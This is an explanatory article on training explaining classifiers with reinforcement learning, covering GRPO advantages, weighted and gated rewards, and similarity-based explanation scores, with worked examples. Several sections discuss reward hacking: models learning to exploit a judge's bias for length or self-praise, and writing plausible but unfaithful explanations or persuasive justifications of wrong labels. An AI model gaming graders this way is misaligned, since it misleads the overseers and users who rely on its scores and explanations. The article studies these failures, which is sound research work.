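# Rewarding classifiers for their explanations, and how models game the graders

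## What does it mean to reward a classifier for its explanation?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories. It might mark a social media post as hateful or acceptable, code as vulnerable or safe, or an image as real or generated. Most classifiers return only a label or a probability that the label applies. A large language model can classify items and also write out its reasons, which makes it an explaining classifier.

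Developers can train such a model by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The reward may depend only on whether the label is right, or also on how good the reasons are. If it includes the reasons, the developer needs a way to score them.

### One post, two kinds of classifier

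*Explainability and Hate Speech*, a study of professional moderators by Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), gives the example post "immigrants are parasites". A platform's written rules might forbid dehumanising comparisons aimed at people because of their national origin. An explaining classifier receives those rules and the post. It first writes a reasoning trace, in which it works through the rules and considers, for instance, whether the author is quoting someone else. It then gives its label, "violation". Finally, it writes the explanation, a short justification for a reader: the post compares immigrants to parasites, which breaks the rule on dehumanising comparisons.

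OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a working product with this layout. The gpt-oss-safeguard models classify text against rules the developer supplies, and they write their reasoning in one channel and their decision in another. The developer can ask for the decision to include a violation flag, the numbers of the rules that apply and a rationale of a sentence or two. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta researchers, describes moderation models that produce a reasoning trace, a label and a probability, but no separate explanation for a reader.

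According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers train a conventional classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled under the rules, and it learns whatever separates the violating examples from the rest. The classifier is not given the rules themselves. For this post, it might return a score of 0.97. If the platform rewrites a rule, the developers have to retrain the classifier.

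The conventional classifier is cheaper, faster and sometimes more accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The case for a classifier that explains its decisions therefore depends partly on whether anyone needs its explanations.

### Who needs the reasons

Some readers have a legal right to explanations. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to send users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its database of these statements, they include the grounds for the decision and the facts behind it, so that users can understand and challenge the decision. A classifier that outputs only a score, such as 0.97, doesn't provide this information.

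How much an explanation helps a moderator depends on what kind it is. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators judge posts in three conditions: the post alone, the post with the text of the rule it supposedly broke, and the post with the offending words marked and tied to parts of the rule. The general rule text made no difference to speed. The marked-up posts saved 1.34 seconds on an average of 18.14, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy, and 84% of the moderators preferred them. Human annotators produced these explanations because the best model available at the time was too unreliable, so a model's own explanations may help moderators less.

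Security analysts also have too much to review. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) says each analyst faces hundreds or thousands of alerts, and argues that a reason for believing an alert shortens the time needed to confirm it. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested explanations with 12 analysts and 12 graduate students, who sorted simulated alerts into real threats and false alarms. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence display alone, 71% with a short written rationale, and 82% with a confidence bar that they could expand into a rationale. Compared with the confidence display alone, only the rise to 82% was statistically significant. One senior analyst said, "Confidence tells me what, rationales tell me why", but novices tended to trust fluent rationales too readily.

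Patients are divided on how much explainability matters. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) and found a general preference for explainable systems. In Karger's German focus groups, reported in *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (2026), about half of those with a view did not mind an opaque system if it performed better. The other half wanted to be able to reconstruct how it reached a result, so that they could trust it, clear up errors and assign responsibility. Answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a dermatology survey in which patients gave explainability more weight than accuracy, and a British citizens' jury study in which 86–92% chose accuracy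 in healthcare when they could not have both.

### Training by reinforcement learning

A developer who wants a model to give reasons could write out good ones and train the model to imitate them. That is supervised fine-tuning, and it often comes first. Reinforcement learning needs no model answer to copy, only a way of scoring what the model writes. For the post above, one round goes as follows:

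1. The model reads the rules and the post and writes several complete outputs. Each output is a rollout. Chance enters into the choice of words, so the rollouts differ, and some may end in the wrong label.
2. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the better rollouts become more probable and the worse ones less probable.
4. The process repeats with other posts, using the adjusted model.

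The field's name for the model in training is the policy, a term that has nothing to do with a platform's content policy.

A common algorithm for the third step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It comes from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, DeepSeekMath. Earlier methods used a second neural network to estimate what reward to expect on a given input. GRPO drops that network and, as *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) sets out, compares each rollout with the others written for the same input. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

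advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four rollouts about the post, and the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one.

| Rollout | Label | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violation (correct) | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | Violation (correct) | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | No violation (wrong) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
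| 4 | No violation (wrong) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of the first two rollouts and lowers that of the last two.

These values follow the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which averages the squared differences over the whole group. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which would give ±0.87 here, and *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If only one of the four is correct, its advantage is about +1.73. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that nearly unanimous groups produce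 larger advantages as a side effect.

The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so every word of the explanation and label in rollout 1 gets the same +1. Suppose rollout 1 contains a careful explanation and rollout 2 an irrelevant one. A label reward depends only on whether the label is correct, so training reinforces both explanations equally.

An explanation reward separates rollouts 1 and 2, which both have the right label. If a grader adds one point for the explanation in rollout 1 and nothing for the other three, the rewards become 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become about +1.5, +0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. Training then reinforces rollout 1 much more strongly than rollout 2.

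Developers have trained moderation models both with and without rewarding their explanations. OpenAI rewarded its internal Safety Reasoner, the tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, for matching the correct judgments of human experts. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on those models' reasoning traces, and warns that the traces can contain invented content. By contrast, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) describes a classifier of hateful and propagandistic memes that is rewarded for its label, its output format and how close its explanation is in meaning to a reference explanation.

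### Why the explanation needs a grader

Checking a label takes one line of code, which compares the model's label with the experts' earlier decision about whether the post is a violation. The experts may be wrong, and their time is expensive, but once they have decided, the check is automatic.

A classifier's explanation, unlike its label, has no stored correct answer to compare it with. Two good explanations of the same label may share hardly any words, and a bad one may differ from a good one by a single false claim. In programming, a compiler can at least check that code is well formed, and software can verify some steps of a mathematical argument. Liu and colleagues observe that content moderation has no "safety compiler" to check a chain of reasoning.

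So a grader has to stand in for the quality that the developer wants. It may be a formula, a separate model trained to give scores, or an LLM judge, which is a language model with instructions to score or accept another model's output. Developers can give the judge two kinds of help:

- A rubric is a written list of criteria. For hate speech it might draw on a proposal that Calabrese and colleagues cite, under which an explanation should at least indicate the author's intent, the abusive words and the target.
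- A reference is trusted material for comparison, such as a human explanation of the same post. The passages that human annotators highlighted as grounds for their decision can serve this purpose.

Even with this help, the grader's number is only a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say that every such scoring method compresses many qualities into one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. In their example, a flawed grader rates a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. They connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

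### What goes into a judge's score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is what the developer wants to reward. Bias is what the judge adds to or subtracts from the score for features that don't improve the output, such as length, a flattering tone or a sentence of self-praise. Noise is random variation, as when a judge gives the same explanation slightly different scores on two occasions. Noise tends to cancel out over many rollouts, but bias doesn't, because the same feature earns the same bonus every time, so training can teach the model to produce that feature.

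Under GRPO, even a small bias in the judge can have a large effect on training. Suppose four rollouts have the correct label and equally good explanations, each worth 0.6, but two of them end with a remark on how thorough the analysis has been, and the judge adds 0.1 for it. The rewards are then 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. Their standard deviation is only 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as in the table above, where the rollouts differed in whether their labels were right. Whenever a group's rollouts are otherwise alike, the formula scales up a small bonus in this way. In a real group, the explanations would also differ in quality, so the closing remark would account for only part of the advantage.

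Grader gaming is a rise in the grader's score without a matching rise in the quality the score is meant to measure. Most papers call this "reward hacking", which Wang, Hao and colleagues define more strictly as growth in the average bias term while average true quality stays level or falls. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything, because reinforcing whatever scored well is enough to produce the behavior.

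Developers cannot observe true quality in ordinary training, so when the score rises, they cannot tell which term is growing. To get around this, the same researchers planted known biases in a judge and tracked the bonus separately.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The sum doesn't define "true quality" for an explanation, which could mean plausibility or faithfulness, two properties that people easily confuse. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. A faithful explanation accurately represents how the model reached its output.

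The post about immigrants illustrates the difference. Suppose that most training posts containing the word "immigrants" were violations, and the model has learned to label posts by that word alone. Its explanation still cites the comparison to parasites. A moderator would find this convincing, and it correctly explains why the post breaks the rules, but it is unfaithful because the comparison played no part in the model's decision. Changing the post to "immigrants are neighbours" would expose this, because the model would still label it a violation.

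This case is invented, but researchers have found real ones by a similar method. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used a second language model to change particular concepts in a question, estimated how much each concept affected the answers, and compared the result with what the explanations implied. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias on a task designed to test for it, and some explanations of answers to medical questions were misleading about which evidence had affected those answers.

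Which property matters more depends on the reader. A moderator deciding about one post mainly needs a correct account of the post and the rule, while someone checking whether the classifier will label the next thousand posts correctly needs to know what drives its labels. Faithfulness is also harder to score, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect tests whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

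A grader that reads only the post, the label and the explanation can judge whether the reasons are convincing and, at best, whether they are correct, but it has no evidence of what produced the label. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that the push for more plausible explanations may make them less faithful, and a reward from such a grader adds to that push.

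## How are the label and the explanation combined in one reward?

GRPO uses a single reward for each rollout, so a developer who scores both the label and the explanation has to combine the two scores. The simplest method is to add them with fixed weights. Some developers instead reward the explanation only when the label is right, and others train the model on labels first and explanations afterwards. The choice of method determines whether a good explanation can offset a wrong label.

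### Adding the scores

The moderation models that Liu and colleagues trained at Meta use a weighted sum of four terms:

reward = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.25 × format + 0.25 × length + 0.25 × rubric

The accuracy term is the label reward. The format term checks that the output has the expected structure. The length term favours outputs within a target range, so that the model doesn't cut its reasoning to nothing. The rubric term scores the reasoning trace, using an LLM judge or human annotations.

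Three quarters of this reward doesn't depend directly on the label. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a rollout that wrongly labels the earlier post "immigrants are parasites" as "no violation" still earns 0.75 with full marks for format, length and rubric. A rollout with the right label and valid format earns only 0.50 if its trace is far too short and fails the rubric. If these two were the whole group, training would make the wrong label more likely.

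That ordering follows from the formula, but nobody has observed it as an actual failure. It may be rare in practice, because a judge who checks whether the trace applies the policy correctly will often mark down a trace that ends in the wrong label.

The classifier of hateful and propagandistic memes in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* uses unequal weights:

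reward = 0.35 × format + 0.35 × label + 0.12 × METEOR + 0.10 × thinking length + 0.08 × explanation length

METEOR is a formula that compares the wording of the explanation with a reference explanation. Each length term has a formula of its own, where L is the length of the text:

- explanation length = exp(−(L − 100)² ÷ (2 × 20²))
- thinking length = 1 if L is at least 150, otherwise exp(−(L − 150)² ÷ (2 × 50²))

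An explanation of exactly 100 words scores 1 on length, one of 80 or 120 words scores about 0.61, and one of 140 words scores about 0.14. The thinking-length term applies to the reasoning trace and penalises only short traces. A trace of length 150 or more scores 1, one of length 100 scores about 0.61, and an empty one scores about 0.01.

Under these weights, a wrong label earns at most 0.65 and a right label in valid format earns at least 0.70, so the right label always earns more. This is no longer guaranteed if the format is broken, because a right label then also earns at most 0.65. The researchers chose the weights that gave the best macro-F1, a measure of how well the model labels each class, on development data. They therefore tuned the balance between label and explanation to improve labeling.

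The same paper has a version of the reward for memes without human labels. The rollouts vote, and a rollout scores 1 for its label if it agrees with a strict majority:

reward = 0.30 × format + 0.20 × majority label + 0.20 × explanation length + 0.30 × thinking length

Half of this reward depends on length alone. The researchers gave thinking length more weight because they expected traces to collapse more easily when no correct label is available. As a result, a rollout that loses the vote can score 0.80, while one that wins it in valid format may score little more than 0.50.

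*Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) gives a model that recognises emotions up to 4.0 points for accuracy and up to 6.0 for everything else. The 6.0 consists of 0.5 for format, 0.5 for the form of the reasoning, 1.0 for citing its hypotheses, 2.0 for consistent evidence and 2.0 for agreement with annotated cues. A completely wrong answer could therefore earn 6.0 points, more than the 4.5 for a fully accurate answer that otherwise earned only the format points.

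| Reward (valid format in every case) | Most a wrong label can earn | Least a right label can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's moderation models | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Meme classifier | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Meme classifier, majority vote as the label | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Emotion recognition, out of 10 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

When two rollouts both have valid format, the one with the right label is certain to score higher only if the label's weight is larger than the combined weight of the remaining terms. This holds for the meme classifier, where the label has a weight of 0.35 and the remaining terms total 0.30. In Meta's reward, a rollout with the wrong label can score higher, because the label's weight is 0.25 and the remaining terms total 0.50.

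These are extreme cases, and the balance also shifts during training. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which trains a model to reason about tumour images, points out that a reward term affects training only when it varies across the rollouts for a question. Once a model has learned the format and the target length, nearly every rollout gets those points, so they no longer separate good rollouts from bad. In Meta's reward, that would leave accuracy and rubric with equal weights. A right label with the worst possible trace and a wrong label with the best possible trace would then both earn 0.75.

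### Paying for the explanation only when the label is right

Gating removes this competition. The developer sets a condition, usually a correct label, and a rollout that fails it gets no reward for its explanation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for two rewards, A and B: a rollout receives A if B reaches a threshold, and 0 in place of A otherwise.

They use gating because weights alone may not set priorities. If one objective is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. In their experiments on mathematics, which rewarded accuracy and short answers, gating the easier reward on the harder one preserved the harder one's priority better than giving it a larger weight did. An explaining classifier could have the same problem, because satisfying a grader may be easier than getting a difficult label right.

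Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, apply a gate to the detection of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Their model reads a function along with the code around it, and writes an analysis and a verdict. An LLM judge scores the output with the help of the public record of the flaw and the code change that fixed it:

reward = 0.4 × outcome + (0.2 × localization + 0.4 × causal reasoning, only if the outcome is right) + format penalty

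The outcome score is +1 if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong. The localization score measures whether the model points to the relevant code, and the causal reasoning score measures whether it explains the cause and effect of the flaw. Each of these two scores can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The format penalty is −0.2 for an invalid format and 0 otherwise.

| Outcome | Localization | Causal reasoning | Reward in valid format |
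|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | not counted | not counted | −0.4 |

With valid format, a right outcome earns between 0.4 and 1.0, and a wrong one always earns −0.4. A right outcome earns at least 0.2 even with invalid format, so no explanation can raise the reward for a wrong answer above the reward for a right one.

The gate in VULPO is stricter than a comparison of labels. The judge decides whether the model found the specific flaw on record, so a model that calls the code vulnerable because of an unrelated problem counts as wrong. For code that the developers have already fixed, the model has to recognise that the flaw is gone. Li and colleagues examined 5,527 cases in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had correctly called code vulnerable, and found that it had named the wrong type of vulnerability in 65.5% of them.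 Some of those answers may still have described the flaw correctly, since the official types overlap, but a gate that checked only "vulnerable" or "safe" would have accepted them all.

A detector of AI-generated images shows that a gate can protect something narrower than an explanation. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkFake*, use four rewards: two for format, one for a correct verdict and one that they call "agentic". For the agentic reward, the model has to predict the probabilities that three specialised detectors would assign to the image being AI-generated. The score works as follows:

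- If the verdict is right, the reward is exp(−average cross-entropy), where cross-entropy measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the detectors' real ones.
- If the verdict is wrong, the reward is 0.
- If software cannot read the output, the reward is −1.

Suppose all three detectors are certain that an image is AI-generated. A model that predicts 0.9 for each detector gets a reward of 0.9, and one that predicts 0.5 gets 0.5. The model's remarks about lighting, texture or edges earn no reward, although they make up most of what a reader sees. Adding the agentic reward raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 84.0%, but this measures the verdicts, not the quality of the explanations.

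### What gating costs

A strict gate ignores the quality of the explanation when the label is wrong. Suppose two rollouts both miss a flaw, but one examines the right lines of code and makes a mistake at the last step, while the other discusses an unrelated function. VULPO's formula gives both −0.4. If every rollout in a group is wrong and the format is valid, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the example. A weighted sum would still give the better analysis a higher reward.

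This matters most on hard tasks, where the model gets few answers right. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked much worse when they skipped supervised fine-tuning, and they attribute this to a shortage of correct rollouts. Only correct rollouts can earn a gated explanation reward, so the method relies on a model that already gets some answers right.

Giving partial credit when the label is wrong also carries a risk. A grader may give high marks to a persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion, and rewarding such arguments would train the model to write more of them. Whether it is better to discard this credit depends on how well the grader can tell a near miss from a convincing mistake.

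Gating also makes the explanation reward depend on the training labels. Suppose a reviewer has mistakenly marked "immigrants are parasites" as acceptable. A rollout that labels it a violation and cites the right rule gets no reward for its explanation, while one that repeats the mistake passes the gate and can get more reward for a good justification. With a weighted sum, an independent judge could at least score the first explanation higher. Liu and colleagues at Meta report that expert moderation labels often need several rounds of review and correction, so such mistakes are a realistic concern. When an LLM judge operates the gate, as in VULPO, the judge's errors have the same effect.

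A correct label may also be a lucky guess. A model that guesses at random between two labels will be right about half the time, and each lucky rollout then earns extra reward for any justification the grader scores highly. VULPO's stricter condition reduces this problem, but it requires a record of the true cause for every example, and few hate speech datasets have anything comparable.

Some researchers have tried softer conditions. *EmotionThinker* (2026), which trains a model to recognise emotions in speech, counts the reasoning score only when better reasoning goes with correct answers across the whole group of rollouts. If the wrong answers have the better reasoning scores, the developers take this as a sign that the scoring model is unreliable on that example.

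Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADReasoner*, reduce the reasoning reward in such groups instead of removing it. Their model listens to a person describing a picture, writes a reasoning trace and gives a label, Alzheimer's disease or healthy. When the wrong rollouts in a group have a higher average reasoning score than the right ones, the developers multiply all the reasoning scores in the group by a shrinkage factor:

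factor = exp(average score of right rollouts − average score of wrong rollouts)

If reasoning scores average 0.5 for the right rollouts and 0.7 for the wrong ones, the factor is about 0.82. Multiplying the scores by it shrinks the gap from 0.20 to about 0.16, but the wrong rollouts still score higher on reasoning. Unlike a strict gate, this method relies on the label reward to offset the remaining gap.

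### Training in stages

A developer can also avoid mixing the two rewards by using them at different times. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) built LEXMA, a system that approves or denies mortgage applications and explains its decisions to loan officers or applicants. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it in two stages of reinforcement learning, each with its own adapter. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that developers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

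1. In the first stage, the reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Training changes only the accuracy adapter, and uses 15,000 applications.
2. In the second stage, the accuracy adapter stays switched on, but the developers freeze it so that it cannot change. Training changes only the tone adapter, and uses 1,000 applications.

The reward in the second stage is the sum of a readability score and a politeness score. Readability is 1 if a standard formula, based on the length of words and sentences, puts the explanation at or below eighth-grade level, and 0 otherwise. Politeness is four times the share of the text made up of polite expressions such as "thank you", capped at 1. Neither score depends on whether the decision is correct, so a wrong decision can earn the full 2 points if its explanation is readable and polite enough.

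The second stage, tone training, improved the qualities it rewarded. Training on accuracy alone had made explanations for applicants harder to read, raising their average reading grade level from 6.9 to 9.4, and tone training lowered it to 6.0. Politeness had also fallen in the first stage and returned to its original level in the second. In a survey, people preferred the final system's messages to the untrained model's in 418 of 536 comparisons, although that result reflects the whole training process and not only the tone stage.

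Freezing the accuracy adapter did not keep the decisions fixed. The model writes its explanation before its decision, and the tone adapter is active while it writes both. Cheng and colleagues describe the decisions as essentially unchanged, since the F1 score for applicant-facing outputs stayed at 0.893. Their other figures show a shift that F1 conceals:

| Applicant-facing outputs | After accuracy training | After tone training |
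|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| Precision | 0.898 | 0.830 |
| Recall | 0.889 | 0.967 |

Precision here is the share of the model's approvals that match a real approval, and recall is the share of real approvals that the model also approved. About 75% of the applications were real approvals. These figures imply that the model went from approving about three quarters of all applications to approving nearly nine tenths. It wrongly approved roughly 60% of the applications that lenders had denied, up from roughly 30%. Learning to be encouraging may have made the model more inclined to approve applications, though the figures don't establish the cause. When Cheng and colleagues used the prompt for loan officers, tone training left accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.851 compared with 0.845.

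Completely separating the label reward from the explanation reward requires two models. In *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection* (2026), specialised vision models decide whether an image is authentic, and a language model then explains the decision but can't change it. Reinforcement learning changes only the language model, so the explanation reward cannot alter a label. The disadvantage is that the explanation comes from a model that didn't make the decision.

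Training the explanation can also be split into stages. *GRIDEX* (2026), a system for explaining why a recording is synthetic speech, first trains the model to find the three regions of the recording that contain the most important evidence. The reward in this stage is the share of the correct regions it finds, plus 0.3 × a score for ranking them in the right order, plus 0.1 for valid format. The next stage trains the model to write the explanation, first using the regions it predicted and then using the correct ones, so it can practise explaining from good evidence.

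ADReasoner uses both stages and a weighted sum. Liu and colleagues first reward only format and label. Once the model reaches a set accuracy on validation data, they phase in two more rewards over a fixed number of steps. One scores the reasoning trace against a reference, and the other, for consistency, estimates how strongly the trace supports the label the model chose. From then on, rollouts with the wrong label can earn both rewards, because the accuracy threshold applies to the model overall and not to each rollout. A trace that strongly supports a wrong diagnosis can earn the full consistency reward.

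### Why a small weight may not protect the label

A cautious developer might weight the label at 0.9 and the explanation at 0.1. A response with the right label then scores at least 0.9, and one with the wrong label scores at most 0.1. The right label always gets the higher reward, but GRPO can still give the explanation a large influence on training.

Suppose all four rollouts for a post have the right label, and the grader scores their explanations 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. The rewards are 0.96, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. GRPO has scaled up a small difference in reward, as it did with the judge's 0.1 bonus for a remark on thoroughness.

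The weight has cancelled out. With a weight of 0.01 on the explanation, the differences between the rewards would be ten times smaller, but so would the standard deviation, and the advantages would still be −1 and +1. (Many versions of the formula add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero. It makes a difference only when the rewards are almost identical.)

The weight limits the explanation's influence when the labels in a group differ. Suppose a group has two right rollouts and two wrong ones, and each pair has explanation scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The rewards are 0.96, 0.98, 0.06 and 0.08, and the advantages are about +0.98, +1.02, −1.02 and −0.98, so the explanation barely affects them. The explanation determines the advantages only when all the rollouts in a group have the same label.

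Groups in which every rollout gives the same label are common in classification, where there are few possible labels. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports that rollouts disagreed on only 21.9% of examples in a text classification task. Liu and colleagues at Meta sampled six answers to each of 677 training examples, and the answers disagreed on 61 of them. A label reward alone provides no training signal for unanimous groups, but with an added explanation reward, these groups can produce most of the updates.

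This is partly what the developer wants, because if every label in a group is already right, only the explanations can improve. But the division also amplifies noise in the grader's scores when the true differences between rollouts are small, as *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows. Leaving out the division improved both quality and diversity in open-ended writing, with a trained scoring model as the grader. It had little effect when the rewards were sparse and free of noise, as they are when software checks an answer against a known solution.

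Gating doesn't solve this problem, because when every label is right, every rollout passes the gate and the explanation scores determine the whole update. Li and colleagues therefore also changed how the advantage is calculated. VULPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference in reward remains a small advantage.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA propose another solution. Their method, GDPO, divides by the standard deviation separately for each reward and applies the weights afterwards. The table compares the three calculations for a reward with weights of 0.9 and 0.1:

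| Group of four rollouts | GRPO | Mean subtracted, no division | GDPO, before its final rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels right; explanation scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | ±1 | ±0.01 | ±0.1 |
| Two labels right, two wrong; all explanation scores 0.7 | ±1 | ±0.45 | ±0.9 |

Without the division, a disagreement about the label has 45 times as much influence as the disagreement about the explanations. Under GDPO, it has nine times as much, the ratio of the two weights. GDPO's final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of examples, so it doesn't bring the advantages in the two kinds of group back to the same size.

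VULPO's own weights give a less extreme contrast, because 60% of its maximum reward depends on the analysis. If all four rollouts find the flaw and its location, but two explain it fully and two partially, the rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, and the advantages are ±0.1. If two rollouts earn 1.0 and two are wrong, the advantages are ±0.7. VULPO also multiplies each advantage by two factors. One is larger for vulnerable code, which is harder to label correctly than safe code, and the other is larger for examples that few rollouts get right. The second factor further reduces the influence of all-correct groups. Li and colleagues say that these groups have zero advantage, which is true under their formula only if the analyses also receive equal scores.

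The division also puts extra weight on the easiest and hardest examples, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). An improvement counts in proportion to 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of rollouts that are correct. This equals 2 when half the rollouts are correct and about 3.3 when 90% or 10% are. Without the division, the weight is the same at every level of difficulty. VULPO's second factor restores the emphasis on hard examples but not on easy ones.

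Omitting the division can also keep the model from learning a behavior that the developer wants to reward. When Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tried this on a task in which models call software tools, the model learned to make correct calls at least as well as with ordinary GRPO, but it failed to learn the required format. A model trained with GDPO learned both. Their experiments cover tool use, mathematics and programming, but none uses a judge's score for an explanation, which is likely to be noisier than a format check.

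## How is the quality of an explanation turned into a score?

However a developer combines the label with the explanation, they must first score the explanation. The methods that take the fewest resources compare the text with a reference explanation or apply a readability formula. Other developers use an LLM judge to check the explanation against known facts, or train a model to rank explanations. One research group has trained a model to predict whether an explanation will lead a person to the right decision.

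### Similarity to a reference explanation

The classifier of hateful and propagandistic memes gets part of its reward from METEOR. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed this formula to evaluate machine translation. It pairs each word of a text with at most one word of the reference, first matching identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. The score follows from the matches:

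- precision (P) = matched words ÷ all words in the text
- recall (R) = matched words ÷ all words in the reference
- Fmean = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)
- penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched words)³
- score = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Recall has most of the weight, so leaving out words that are in the reference lowers the score more than adding words that aren't.

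Suppose the reference explanation is "The comparison with parasites is a violation of the rule on dehumanising language." The table shows how two other explanations score against it.

| Explanation | Matched words | P | R | Chunks | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison with parasites is not a violation of the rule on dehumanising language. | 13 of 14 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Calling people parasites dehumanises them, which the policy forbids. | 3 of 9 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 3 | 0.12 |

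The first explanation scores almost full marks even though it contradicts the reference, while the second agrees with the reference and scores close to zero. A label reward doesn't detect the contradiction, since a model could label the post a violation and then explain that it isn't one.

METEOR is also more reliable for averages than for single texts. On Chinese-to-English translation, Banerjee and Lavie found that METEOR's scores had a correlation of 0.964 with human ratings when they compared whole translation systems, but only 0.331 for individual translations. The lower figure is more relevant here because a training reward scores individual explanations.

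The method also needs a reference for every training example. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, GPT-4o wrote the references, and human annotators rated them about 4 out of 5 on average. The METEOR reward therefore trains the classifier to write like GPT-4o.

BERTScore is more flexible because it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in its context. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so it would give the second explanation more credit than METEOR does. But because it averages over words, a single "not" may hardly change the score. The meme researchers used BERTScore only to evaluate their model, and they treat both measures as signs of similarity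 to the reference, not of faithfulness or sound logic. Others have used BERTScore as a reward for training models to summarise text.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, compare whole explanations instead of single words. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams and to explain its answers. Tutors had written a step-by-step explanation for each question. A small encoder turns the tutor's explanation and the model's explanation into one embedding each. Cosine similarity then measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

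Any two exam explanations are fairly similar by this measure, even if they concern different questions. The researchers therefore subtract the similarity to an average explanation from their data:

reward = 4 × (similarity to the tutor's explanation − similarity to the average explanation)

If the two similarities are 0.85 and 0.65, the reward is 0.80. A vague explanation with similarities of 0.68 and 0.65 earns 0.12. Multiplying the difference by 4 spreads the rewards over roughly the range from 0 to 1. The model also earns points for a correct answer, the required format and a reasoning trace that isn't empty. These points are added without a gate.

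To compare rewards, Pappone and colleagues repeated the training with an LLM judge and with ROUGE-L, a formula based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. ROUGE-L has the same weakness as METEOR and would score the negated explanation above at about 0.96. Three other language models then compared explanations from the trained models in pairs. These comparisons produced Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

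| Explanation reward | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Encoder similarity | 1554.4 |
| Encoder similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 1507.1 |
| LLM judge | 1480.6 |
| No reinforcement learning, only textbook training and supervised fine-tuning | 1484.7 |

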